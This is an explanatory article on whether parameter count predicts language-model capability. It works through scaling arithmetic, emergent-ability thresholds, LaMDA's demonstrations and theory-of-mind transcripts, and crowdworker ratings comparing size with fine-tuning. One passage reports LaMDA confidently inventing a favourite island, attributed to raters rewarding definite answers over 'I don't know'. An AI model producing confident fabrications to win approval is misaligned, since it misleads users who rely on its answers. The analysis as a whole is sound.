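# Does parameter count track AI capability? LaMDA's dialogue skill and the dispute over thresholds

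## Parameters, training compute and what counts as a threshold

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and its parameter count is the number of adjustable values inside it. Parameter counts grew fast between 2018 and 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes the largest models growing from 100 million parameters to 17 billion, and introduces OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Because each increase had brought better results, and the counts were public and easy to compare, parameter count became a common shorthand for a model's capability, or even its intelligence.

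Google's LaMDA, a family of conversational models announced in 2021 and documented in January 2022, is a good test of whether parameter count tracks capability. Human raters scored its dialogue at three sizes, and closely related models supplied much of the early evidence that some abilities seem to appear suddenly once a model is big enough. Interpreting that evidence requires a few definitions and some simple arithmetic.

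### What a parameter is, and what it costs

The network behind a language model starts out as a mathematical function of random numbers, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Training adjusts these numbers, called parameters, without anyone writing facts into the model by hand.

Text goes into the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and a probability of one gives zero.

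Write N for the number of parameters. Storage grows in direct proportion to N: at two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 fills 350 gigabytes. So does computation, near enough. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count about 2N operations for each token a model processes, because each parameter enters one multiplication and one addition. (Another term grows with the length of the text, but in the models they studied it was small enough to drop.) Training costs more. After each prediction the procedure works backwards through the network to find how every parameter should change, and this backward pass takes about twice the computation of the prediction. That makes 2N + 4N = 6N operations per training token. With D tokens of training text, the training compute C is

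C = 6ND.

For GPT-3, N is 175 billion and D is 300 billion, so C = 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The appendix to the GPT-3 paper gives 3.14 × 10²³ because it uses the exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine running at a thousand trillion operations a second would need about ten years to perform that many.

The formula also shows why size alone doesn't fully describe a training run. For a fixed compute budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens, a trade-off that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) derives directly from the equation. Brown and colleagues estimate that the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 took 4.8 × 10²¹ operations to train, and that RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters, took 4.3 × 10²¹. The GPT-3 model is more than seven times larger but used nearly the same compute, because it processed 300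 billion tokens while RoBERTa-Large processed 2 trillion.

Researchers define the parameter count, N, in different ways. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, while other researchers count all parameters. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, embeddings make up nearly a third of the parameters in the smallest GPT-3 model and under half a percent in the largest, so the choice matters mostly for small models.

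A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its network into blocks and sends each token through only a few of them. Its total parameters determine how much storage it needs, while its active parameters, those used for any one token, determine the computation. In a dense model like GPT-3 the two counts are the same. For a mixture-of-experts model, the N in C = 6ND has to be the active count, so a headline figure that gives the total suggests more computation than the model uses.

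### Training, prompting and the score

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for a single task. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts worked examples in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 tests, and the model continues the pattern with its parameters unchanged. A one-shot prompt contains one example, and a zero-shot prompt contains none.

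These choices greatly affect scores. The table shows the percentage of two-digit addition problems that each of the eight GPT-3 models answered correctly, as Brown and colleagues report.

| Parameters | No examples | One example | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 350 million | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| 760 million | 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.1 | 12.1 | 8.9 |
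| 6.7 billion | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

The 13-billion-parameter model in the table scores 15, 73 or 56 percent depending on the prompt, and one example in the prompt produces a higher score than fifty. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to elicit it, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

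### Three things people mean by capability

"Capability" can mean a score on one task, a general level of ability over many tasks, or intelligence. Claims about model size tend to shift between these meanings.

Performance varies widely between tasks. The largest GPT-3 model adds two-digit numbers perfectly when given fifty examples. When asked to restore a word spelled backwards, it succeeds 0.44 percent of the time, hardly better than the model a thirteenth of its size. Measuring general ability therefore requires combining tasks. Brown and colleagues plot an average over 42 benchmarks, which rises steadily with model size, but they warn against treating it as a "rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". Their caution is fair, because adding twenty backwards-spelling tests to the average would flatten the curve.

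*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) separates intelligence from capability, defining intelligence as using capabilities ever more efficiently, "cheaper and faster", and summing it up as "less is more". If that is right, the smaller of two models with equal scores would have the better claim to intelligence, because it uses fewer parameters to get the same result. Other definitions would give other answers, but benchmark comparisons across model sizes measure task scores, and a conclusion about intelligence needs a further argument.

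"Track" is just as loose. The weakest reading is correlation, meaning that larger models tend to score higher. A stronger reading is prediction, meaning that a curve fitted to small models can be used to state in advance what a larger one will score. The strongest is causation, meaning that changing the parameter count alone, with the data, training method and prompt held fixed, changes the result.

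A correlation between parameter count and capability is easy to over-read, because training compute often rises with parameter count. All eight GPT-3 models saw 300 billion tokens, so by C = 6ND their training compute is exactly proportional to their size, and plotting their performance against size gives the same shape as plotting it against compute. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that most dense model families have this property. They also say that no single proxy captures all of scale, citing DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has a quarter as many parameters as the company's earlier Gopher but used similar training compute.

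The answer also depends on which capability is being predicted. A forecaster might predict the average of 42 benchmarks well and still miss badly on backwards spelling. If intelligence means efficiency, adding parameters could raise or lower it, depending on whether the gain in ability is large enough to offset the extra resources the model uses.

### Emergent abilities: sharpness and unpredictability

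Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind.

Taken literally, the definition covers even a score that starts at chance and then climbs gradually. Wei and colleagues go on to describe a more dramatic pattern, in which performance stays near chance up to a critical scale, the threshold, and then rises well above it. They add that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models.

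Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, name two properties claimed for emergent abilities, sharpness (an apparently instantaneous move from absent to present) and unpredictability about the scale at which this happens. Later writers disagree on whether either one belongs in the definition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, includes abruptness in its definition. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, reviews the concept from physics to sociology, takes novelty as its defining feature, and finds that no one has established discontinuity or unpredictability as either necessary or sufficient. Some of the dispute over whether emergent abilities are "real" arises because people have different properties in mind.

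Sharpness and unpredictability are independent. Water at sea level boils abruptly at a known temperature, while a share price can drift for months without a jump and still be impossible to forecast. In the best-known objection to emergence, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute the sharpness to the researcher's choice of metric. Their explanation, even if correct, gives no way to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, according to Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, who told Quanta Magazine (2024) that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". Unpredictability matters more than sharpness to anyone who has to plan around the next model, and Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, puts it first among the reasons to care about emergence.

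The threshold for an ability can vary between models, as Wei and colleagues point out. They count 14 tasks on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion scored near chance, while PaLM, a later Google model, beat chance with 62 billion. They suggest better training data and a different architecture as possible reasons. Nobody had tested every difference between the models, because doing so would have taken too much computing power.

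### How a plot can make or hide a threshold

Model sizes in one family can span a factor of a thousand, so researchers usually plot scores against the logarithm of size, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. This changes the shape of the curve. Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) gives a made-up example in which accuracy rises linearly with parameters, Y = 25 + 0.3X. With X in billions, a model with 100 million parameters scores 25.03 percent, one with 1 billion scores 25.3, one with 10 billion scores 28, and one with 100 billion scores 55. These four points are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, but the gains between them are 0.27, 2.7 and 27 points, so the curve looks flat at first and then rises sharply. Any straight line replotted on a logarithmic axis has a slope proportional to X, so its right-hand end always looks steep.

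The leap in this example is an illusion, but the forecaster would still have some real difficulty. On a test of 1,000 four-option questions, the standard error near chance is about 1.4 points. The 1-billion-parameter model would look like it was guessing, and the 10-billion-parameter model would score only about two standard errors above chance.

The choice of axis does not explain much of the jump in two-digit addition. With fifty examples in the prompt, the score rises by less than one point per billion parameters between 2.7 and 6.7 billion, and by about seven points per billion between 6.7 and 13 billion, so the curve still bends upward on a linear axis.

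Reading-group slides from Stanford (2026) describe another way that a smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in accuracy. If loss falls as a power of model size, and an answer counts only when every token in it is right, accuracy follows y = exp(−A·e^(−αx)), where x is the logarithm of size, α sets how quickly loss falls, and A collects the constants, including answer length. With the slides' values, A = 10,000 and α = 10, accuracy goes from 10 to 90 percent while the model grows by about a third. Anyone who knew A and α could calculate exactly where this jump occurs. But an α of 10 is very high compared with the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for loss on ordinary text. With their value, the model would have to grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁷ for the same rise in accuracy. The mechanism can produce a sudden jump only where loss on the answers falls far faster than loss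 on text in general, which may be true of some tasks but has to be shown for each.

Whether a threshold appears also depends on how many models were trained, and at what sizes. In the last column of the table, the models with 1.3, 13 and 175 billion parameters score 4.5, 55.5 and 100, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with no flat stretch. The four sizes that OpenAI offered through its programming interface (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion) score 4.1, 4.5, 11.9 and 100. With only those four, the ability seems to arrive somewhere in the 26-fold gap between the two largest, although the 13-billion model already got more than half the problems right.

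Testing only a few model sizes can also make noise look like a threshold. CommitmentBank is a reading test about whether a passage commits its speaker to a claim, and the GPT-3 team used a set of only 56 questions from it. With no examples in the prompt, the models with 1.3, 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 19.6, 19.6, 19.6 and 46.4 percent. Taken alone, these scores look like a clear case of emergence. But the other four models scored 0 (125 million), 32.1 (350 million), 8.9 (760 million) and 28.6 percent (6.7 billion), so the second-smallest model in the family beats every other except the largest, which leads it by eight questions. A study with three sizes cannot distinguish a sudden jump between two sizes from a gradual rise.

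## What Google reported about LaMDA in 2021

Google presented the first public evidence about LaMDA on 18 May 2021 at I/O, its annual developer conference, but gave no model sizes to compare. Chief executive Sundar Pichai showed a recorded conversation between a Google team and LaMDA, which played Pluto. In a second conversation, the model played a paper airplane.

### The demonstrations at Google I/O

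Speaking as Pluto, LaMDA objected to being thought "just a random ice ball", according to Trusted Reviews' *Google LaMDA lets you converse with a paper airplane*. Speaking as a paper airplane, it called its questioner "my good friend", according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can have eerily human-like conversations* (2021). In remarks published in CRN's *CEO Sundar Pichai's 11 Top Remarks At Google I/O 2021* (2021), Pichai stressed that nobody wrote the replies in advance. LaMDA brought up the New Horizons spacecraft and the coldness of space because both were in its training data. Pichai also said that the model sometimes had Pluto doing flips or playing fetch with the moon, and sometimes failed to keep the conversation going, but he didn't say how often these failures occurred.

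Google's *LaMDA*, a blog post published the same day, names two qualities of a good reply, sensibleness (it makes sense in context) and specificity (it relates clearly to that context). If someone mentions starting guitar lessons, "that's nice" is sensible but would fit almost any remark. A reply about one's mother's vintage Martin guitar is both sensible and specific.

Google credited these two qualities to training on dialogue, which it said most other language models lacked, and to fine-tuning, which it said could significantly improve both. Romal Thoppilan, Daniel De Freitas and colleagues documented the model in *LaMDA* (January 2022), which reports that dialogue made up half of the pre-training data and that web pages, Wikipedia and code made up the rest. The 2021 blog post gives no parameter count or scores and doesn't mention size as a reason for the model's fluency. Other Google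 papers later in 2021 tested LaMDA models on code and on following instructions, but ratings of its conversation at different sizes weren't published until the 2022 paper.

That paper also includes a role-play much like the Pluto one. Thoppilan and colleagues set LaMDA up to play Mount Everest with a one-line greeting in the mountain's voice. They call the sample transcripts in the paper "real, albeit cherry-picked". They then had crowdworkers hold their own conversations with the model, and had others label the replies. The raters found that 91 percent of the replies fitted the role and 65 percent were helpful, meaning both correct and useful. Roughly 30 percent contained facts that the raters couldn't trace to a known source. The version without fine-tuning stayed in character almost as well, at 85 percent, but only 18 percent of its replies were helpful. Staying in character, which made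 the Pluto conversation striking, seems to have been easier for LaMDA than being helpful.

### Alice's glasses and Anthony's book

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief story, in which one character moves an object while another is away. The person taking the test has to say where the absent character will look on returning. The right answer is the object's original place.

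Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas described giving LaMDA a story about Alice and Bob in a December 2021 essay, *Do large language models understand us?*. Alice puts her glasses in a drawer and leaves the room. Bob sneaks in, "unbeknownst to Alice", and hides them under a sofa cushion. When asked where Alice would look first, LaMDA answered that she would look in the drawer and added that Bob had moved the glasses. Agüera y Arcas argues that such an answer requires modeling both characters, including what each knows. This argument supports his larger thesis, repeated in the version published in spring 2022, that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense".

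The same essay reports that LaMDA, when asked for its favourite island, named Crete, though it has never been anywhere. Agüera y Arcas calls this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking with no concern for whether one's words are true. He attributes it to the fine-tuning, in which human raters marked down "I don't know" as unspecific and rewarded definite, sensible answers, so "bullshit is precisely what we've requested". If he is right, the confident reply about Crete comes from the labels, and a smaller model trained on the same labels might well produce a similar one.

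An appendix to the 2022 paper contains a less flattering transcript. In one story, Anthony leaves a book on a table, and Sonya moves it to a drawer while he is out of the room. LaMDA answered that Anthony would look in the drawer, "because that is where he expects it to be". The user corrected the model, explaining that Anthony should look on the table. The user then gave LaMDA the Sally-Anne story, the best-known version of the test, in which Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box. LaMDA correctly answered that Sally would look in the basket because the marble was there when she left.

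LaMDA failed and passed within one conversation with the same parameters, so size can't explain the difference in result. The correction may explain it, since it worked as an example in the prompt, like the single example that helped the larger GPT-3 models with addition. Familiarity may also have helped, since the Sally-Anne story dates from 1985 and its answer had probably appeared many times in the training text. The wording may matter too, because Alice's story states that she doesn't know what Bob did, while Anthony's leaves this to be inferred. The transcripts don't show which of these mattered, or whether LaMDA chose correctly between two places by chance.

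### What a chosen transcript can support

A transcript can show that a behaviour is possible, which is useful when people doubt that a machine could do it at all. One real example of a language model distinguishing a character's belief from the facts disproves the claim that no language model ever does so. By the same logic, Anthony's book shows that LaMDA could fail.

Selection makes it very hard to judge how often LaMDA passed. Suppose one model guesses between the two places and is right half the time, while a competent model is right 95 percent of the time. If the tester runs one story and publishes the result either way, a correct answer is about twice as likely to come from the competent model. Now suppose the tester runs three stories and publishes a success if there is one. The guesser produces at least one success with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, and the competent model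 almost always does, so the published transcript is very weak evidence for either. A correct reason, like the one LaMDA gave for Sally, makes pure guessing less likely, but LaMDA gave an equally fluent reason for its wrong answer about Anthony.

Agüera y Arcas acknowledges in a note that his exchanges with LaMDA are anecdotal. He considers them typical, but adds that some of its replies were off-target or nonsensical. He doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate how often this happened.

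*Do large language models understand us?* explains that LaMDA generated about 20 candidate replies, filtered out the unsafe ones, ranked the rest using its own predictions of how people would rate them, and showed the user only the top one. A good answer might therefore reflect the ranking as much as the network's ability to produce that answer on the first try, and both depend on fine-tuning as well as size.

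Testing whether size matters would require giving the same stories to LaMDA models of several sizes, many times, with the same training and prompt. Neither the essay nor the appendix reports such a comparison. The most famous judgement based on LaMDA transcripts came in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded from his conversations with it that it was sentient. Google and most researchers rejected his claim.

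### A controlled test

A team that included Agüera y Arcas later ran a proper experiment, reported in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024). The team wrote seven new stories of about 200 words, each with 20 true-or-false statements. Ten of the statements concern mental states nested two to six deep ("I think you believe" counts as two), and the other ten concern plain facts in the story, to check comprehension. Half of each kind are true.

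The team gave each model every statement under four conditions, which varied the prompt and the order of the words "true" and "false". This produced 280 answers about mental states per model. The model's answer was whichever of the two words it assigned a higher probability. For comparison, 29,259 people in the UK each judged one statement.

| | Parameters | Fine-tuning | Mental states, % correct | Facts, % correct |
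|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 35 billion | none | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 175 billion | instructions | 52.5 | 62.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | none | 59.3 | 59.6 |
| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | instructions | 84.3 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | instructions, human feedback | 88.6 | 94.3 |
| People (majority answer) | – | – | 90.4 | 97.5 |

LaMDA answered "true" to every statement, including the plain facts. It wasn't doing the task, so its 50 percent score is hardly evidence about theory of mind either way. Street and colleagues also tested a different system from the one in the transcripts. They used a 35-billion-parameter LaMDA without fine-tuning, a size that doesn't appear in the 2022 paper, while Agüera y Arcas had talked to a fine-tuned version.

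A model can also score higher because it tends to give one kind of answer. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared models with 1,907 people and found that Meta's LLaMA2 beat the human participants at detecting faux pas. Follow-up tests showed that this lead was illusory, possibly because the model tended to attribute ignorance to the characters.

The most informative comparison in the table is between PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which have the same parameter count and pre-training, so instruction fine-tuning accounts for the whole 25-point gap between them. Street and colleagues suggest that the potential for theory of mind may arise somewhere between 175 and 540 billion parameters, and that a model then needs fine-tuning to realise it, but they say that testing this would take more models. The lower bound is weakly supported because it depends on GPT-3.5, which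 came from a different company and had different training. GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to the phrasing of the question. It answered "true" 44 percent of the time when "true" came first and 23 percent when "false" came first, so the way the question was asked may explain at least part of its low score.

The comparison with people also needs care, because the human figure is the accuracy of the majority answer to each statement, which can be far higher than a typical person's accuracy. If 60 percent of people answered each statement correctly, the majority answer would score 100 percent. The paper's abstract also reports that GPT-4 beat adults on the most deeply nested statements. GPT-4 scored 93 percent and adults scored 82 percent, but with 56 answers each, the team's own test found no significant difference. The 2024 abstract credits the best models with "a generalised capacity" for theory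 of mind. The abstract of the journal version, Street and colleagues (2026), omits that phrase and refers instead to performance on the tasks.

### Newer false-belief tests

Whether a larger model outperforms a smaller one can depend on the question asked. In *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023), a smaller and a larger version of Google's PaLM 2 both scored 87 percent on a standard false-belief test. When they had to choose an action based on what a character believed, the smaller model scored 16 percent and the larger scored 30 percent, only slightly above the 26 percent expected from random guessing.

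Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran the kind of test that the LaMDA transcripts couldn't replace. They took 192 passages from a 2023 study led by Trott, covering 12 false-belief scenarios in 16 versions each, and gave them to 41 models whose sizes are public. In half the passages the character sees the object move, so a model that always picks the old location scores only 50 percent. The versions also vary which location is mentioned first and which last, to catch models that just repeat the most recent one.

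Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4 percent and the best was 74.5, compared with 82.7 for people. (These are fairly small open models, well behind the strongest systems of 2026, so the scores don't mark the limit of what AI can do.) Accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. If that rate held for LaMDA, its largest version (137 billion parameters) would score about 15 points higher than its smallest (2 billion). One or two stories are too few to reveal a difference of that size.

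Parameter count was the only significant predictor of accuracy in this study once the number of training tokens and instruction fine-tuning were also considered. Together, the three factors explained only 44 percent of the variation between models, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored highest, ahead of the 32-billion-parameter version. Its score is also evidence against a general minimum of 175 billion parameters, at least for simple false-belief stories, which involve less nesting than most of the statements Street and colleagues used.

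This is a correlation across finished models, which differ in many ways. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) instead follows models through pre-training. It compares OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of roughly the same sizes trained on about a tenth as many tokens. Improvement on the false-belief task depended on both model size and the number of tokens seen, so although the 41-model study found no token effect, that doesn't mean training data is irrelevant.

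Reliably passing a theory-of-mind test doesn't show how a model does it. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the internals of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with about 14 billion parameters. They found components in its middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and separate components in later layers that retrieve the answer. The tracking also contributes when the outdated representation is a photograph instead of a belief, so it is not specific to minds. This undercuts the inference that Agüera y Arcas drew from Alice's glasses, because a model could pass by detecting a mismatch, without any mechanism devoted to other minds. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has belief-specific computations.

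## How crowdworkers rated LaMDA at three sizes

For its January 2022 paper, Google had models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters continue the same conversations, and crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online for pay) labeled the replies. Unlike a hand-picked transcript, these labels can show how often LaMDA replied well and whether a smaller model did just as well. Google tested two versions of each size. PT had only pre-training, while the version the paper calls LaMDA also had all of the fine-tuning.

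### What the raters judged

The quality test consists of 1,477 short conversations, each missing its next line. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues assembled it to test Meena, an earlier Google chatbot, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). They started with 315 opening lines such as "How are you?", some from transcripts of a chatbot contest, and extended these into 500 two-turn and 662 three-turn conversations.

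Five crowdworkers judge whether each reply is sensible, specific and interesting. A reply is interesting if it would catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or if it is witty, unexpected or insightful. For example, telling someone to throw a ball by picking it up and then throwing it is sensible and specific but not interesting. Under the instructions in Google's appendix, raters must treat a factual error as a failure to make sense and choose the lower label whenever they are unsure. LaMDA's overall quality score, SSI, is the average of the three scores.

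Raters answer the questions in order. If a rater doesn't find a reply sensible, the other two questions never appear and count as "no". If the rater finds it sensible but not specific, interestingness automatically counts as "no". A model therefore can't score higher on specificity than on sensibleness, or higher on interestingness than on specificity. An improvement in sensibleness alone can also raise all three scores.

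Even a trivial program can score high on sensibleness. Adiwardana and colleagues wrote one that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70 percent of its replies sensible and none of them specific. A model that scores 77 percent on sensibleness is only seven points ahead of this program.

Safety and groundedness have their own tests, with three raters per reply. The safety test uses 1,458 turns from conversations in which people tried to provoke the model into breaking Google's safety rules, which cover harm, unjust bias and misinformation. A reply passes only if, for every rule, at least two raters find no violation. The groundedness test uses 784 turns from an existing collection of conversations about factual topics. Raters decide whether a reply makes a claim about the world, and whether a known source supports it. Groundedness is the share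 of replies making such claims that are supported. Informativeness is the share of all replies that make supported claims, so a remark like "That's a great idea" lowers informativeness but doesn't affect groundedness.

### How a majority vote bends a smooth change

A reply counts as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of the five raters say yes. If each rater independently says yes with probability p, the probability of a majority is

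10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

where the terms cover exactly three, four and five yes votes. When p is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, the majority says yes 16, 50 or 84 percent of the time. A 40-point change in what individual raters think becomes a 68-point change in the score. Near the bottom, the vote has the opposite effect: a rise in p from 0.1 to 0.2 moves the score only from 1 to 6 percent.

A plot of voted scores can therefore look flatter at the ends and steeper in the middle than a plot of individual opinions. But even at its steepest, the voted score rises only 1.9 points for each point in p, so voting can exaggerate a gradual improvement but not make it sudden. Requiring every token of a long answer to be right can produce a much sharper bend.

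The calculation also assumes that every reply divides the raters equally. If raters were unanimous about each reply, the vote would change nothing, and the score would be the share of good replies. Real ratings fall between these extremes. On this test, Adiwardana and colleagues found 76 percent agreement between raters on sensibleness and 66 percent on specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity.

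PT's sensibleness score rises from 76.6 percent at 2 billion parameters to 80.2 percent at 137 billion. If every reply had the same chance of being judged sensible by a rater, those scores would mean that individual raters approved about 65.1 and 67.5 percent of replies, so the vote would have turned a 2.4-point gain into a 3.6-point gain.

### From PT to LaMDA

Even PT samples 16 candidate replies and keeps the one that scores best on a combination of likelihood and length. LaMDA chooses between candidates differently, has had further training, and can search for information.

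Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA to collect quality labels and 8,000 to collect safety labels, and other crowdworkers rated the replies. Google then fine-tuned the model to predict each rating from the conversation, the reply and the name of the quality being rated, such as "sensible". The same network can then write a reply and grade it by processing a few extra tokens.

Google used this grading ability in two ways. It scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data, kept the best 800,000, and trained the model further on those. It also used the predicted ratings for the filtering and ranking of candidate replies that Agüera y Arcas described. Candidates that pass the safety filter are ranked by

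3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

where each P is the predicted probability of a "yes". A candidate with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 3.1. One with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 3.2 and wins, although it is less likely to make sense.

LaMDA picks its replies with a formula that uses the same three labels as the quality test, so it is predicting the grades that raters will give. The safety test is also close to the training, because its conversations come from the same collection effort as the training data. The fine-tuned model's scores show how well it learned these criteria, and they may overstate the improvement that people using other criteria would see.

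A further round of fine-tuning trained LaMDA to use a search system, a calculator and a translator. LaMDA drafts a reply, sends queries to these tools, and rewrites the draft using the results. In one of Google's examples, a user asks about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the draft suggests that she inspired the painter Miró, whose active years ended before her first solo exhibitions. Two searches find no support for the claim, so LaMDA drops it and instead mentions her practice of Japanese flower arrangement, which appears in one of the results. With search, a model can use facts that aren't stored in its parameters, so a small model has less of a disadvantage.

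### The scores

Google's appendix F gives these percentages. The column marked "partial" is a model with the quality and safety fine-tuning but without the search tools.

| Measure | PT, 2B | PT, 8B | PT, 137B | Partial, 137B | LaMDA, 2B | LaMDA, 8B | LaMDA, 137B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 76.6 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 92.8 | 81.8 | 88.0 | 92.3 |
| Specificity | 46.5 | 46.5 | 49.8 | 77.1 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 79.0 |
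| Interestingness | 10.8 | 11.3 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 23.4 | 22.2 | 25.7 |
| Safety | 84.8 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 94.6 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 95.2 |
| Groundedness | 45.0 | 47.1 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 53.0 | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| Informativeness | 29.2 | 29.5 | 41.3 | 50.5 | 41.8 | 50.2 | 62.3 |

Every PT and LaMDA score is higher at 137 billion parameters than at 2 billion, but a smaller LaMDA model often scores higher than a larger PT model. The SSI, the average of the three quality scores, is 44.6 for the smallest PT model and 48.6 for the largest, a gain of 4 points from nearly 70 times as many parameters. Fine-tuning the smallest model raises its SSI to 60.0.

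The fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model scores higher than the 137-billion-parameter PT model on five of the six measures, all but groundedness. It leads by 25 points on specificity, 8 on interestingness and 6 on safety. Its leads on sensibleness (1.6 points) and informativeness (0.5) are small enough to be chance, so those two are safer to treat as ties. Ranking the models by parameter count would therefore give the wrong order on three measures and the right order only on groundedness. The larger model took about 320 times as many operations to pre-train, according to figures from Wei and colleagues.

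At 137 billion parameters, fine-tuning LaMDA for quality and safety raises groundedness from 57.9 to 67.9 percent, and adding search raises it to 73.2 percent. Roughly two thirds of the gain therefore comes before the model can look anything up. Search does more for informativeness, adding 11.8 points after an earlier gain of 9.2, but does not improve sensibleness.

Fine-tuning raises sensibleness more in larger models, by 5.2 points at 2 billion parameters, 8.9 at 8 billion and 12.1 at 137 billion. This may be because larger models write better candidate replies, or because they predict the raters' judgements better and so pick better from the same candidates. Google could have separated these explanations by having the smallest model write the replies and the largest rank them. Some of the benefit of extra parameters appears only after fine-tuning, so PT's scores alone would understate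 it.

Because of the gating rule, dividing specificity by sensibleness gives the share of sensible replies that were also specific. For PT this share is 61, 59 and 62 percent at the three sizes, flat within sampling error. For the fine-tuned LaMDA models it falls with size, from 91 to 88 to 86 percent. Their specificity score still rose, from 74.8 to 79.0, only because more of their replies were sensible.

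In a blog post accompanying the paper, Google wrote that quality generally improves with parameter count, while safety does not seem to benefit from scaling alone. The table doesn't support that contrast very well. Between the smallest and largest PT models, safety rises by 3.2 points, sensibleness by 3.6 and specificity by 3.3. These gains reduce the share of unsafe replies by about a fifth and the share of replies that don't make sense by about a sixth. Fine-tuning improves safety much more than size does, but the same is true of sensibleness and specificity.

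### Would a larger model have done it without fine-tuning?

The paper suggests that a model without fine-tuning might need to be "multiple orders of magnitude larger" than the 137-billion-parameter PT model to reach LaMDA's 92.3 percent sensibleness. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The paper gives no calculation, but the table allows a rough one.

PT gains 3.6 points between 2 and 137 billion parameters. That is a 68.5-fold increase in size, or 1.84 tenfold increases, so PT gains 1.96 points per tenfold increase. The remaining gap is 92.3 − 80.2 = 12.1 points. At a constant rate, closing it would take 12.1 / 1.96, or about six, more tenfold increases, giving a model with around 2 × 10¹⁷ parameters, more than a million times as many as LaMDA.

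A straight line in percentage points eventually passes 100 percent, which is impossible. A common alternative is a straight line in log-odds, which have no upper limit. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the share of sensible replies, so each equal step multiplies the ratio of sensible to non-sensible replies by the same amount. PT goes from 1.186 to 1.399 in log-odds, or 0.116 per tenfold increase in parameters, and 92.3 percent corresponds to 2.484. At that rate, closing the remaining gap of 1.085 would take about nine more tenfold increases.

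Both answers are consistent with "multiple orders of magnitude", but neither is precise. If sampling error means PT's true gain could be anywhere from 0.6 to 6.6 points, the straight line in percentage points gives anywhere from about three to nearly forty tenfold increases. A forecast that far beyond the tested sizes also assumes that the trend doesn't change.

The same calculation gives very different results for the other measures.

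| Measure | PT's gain from 2B to 137B, points | Gap from PT to LaMDA at 137B, points | Further tenfold increases, line in points | Further tenfold increases, line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 3.6 | 12.1 | 6 | 9 |
| Specificity | 3.3 | 29.2 | 16 | 19 |
| Interestingness | 5.0 | 9.9 | 4 | 3 |
| Safety | 3.2 | 7.2 | 4 | 7 |
| Groundedness | 12.9 | 15.3 | 2 | 2 |
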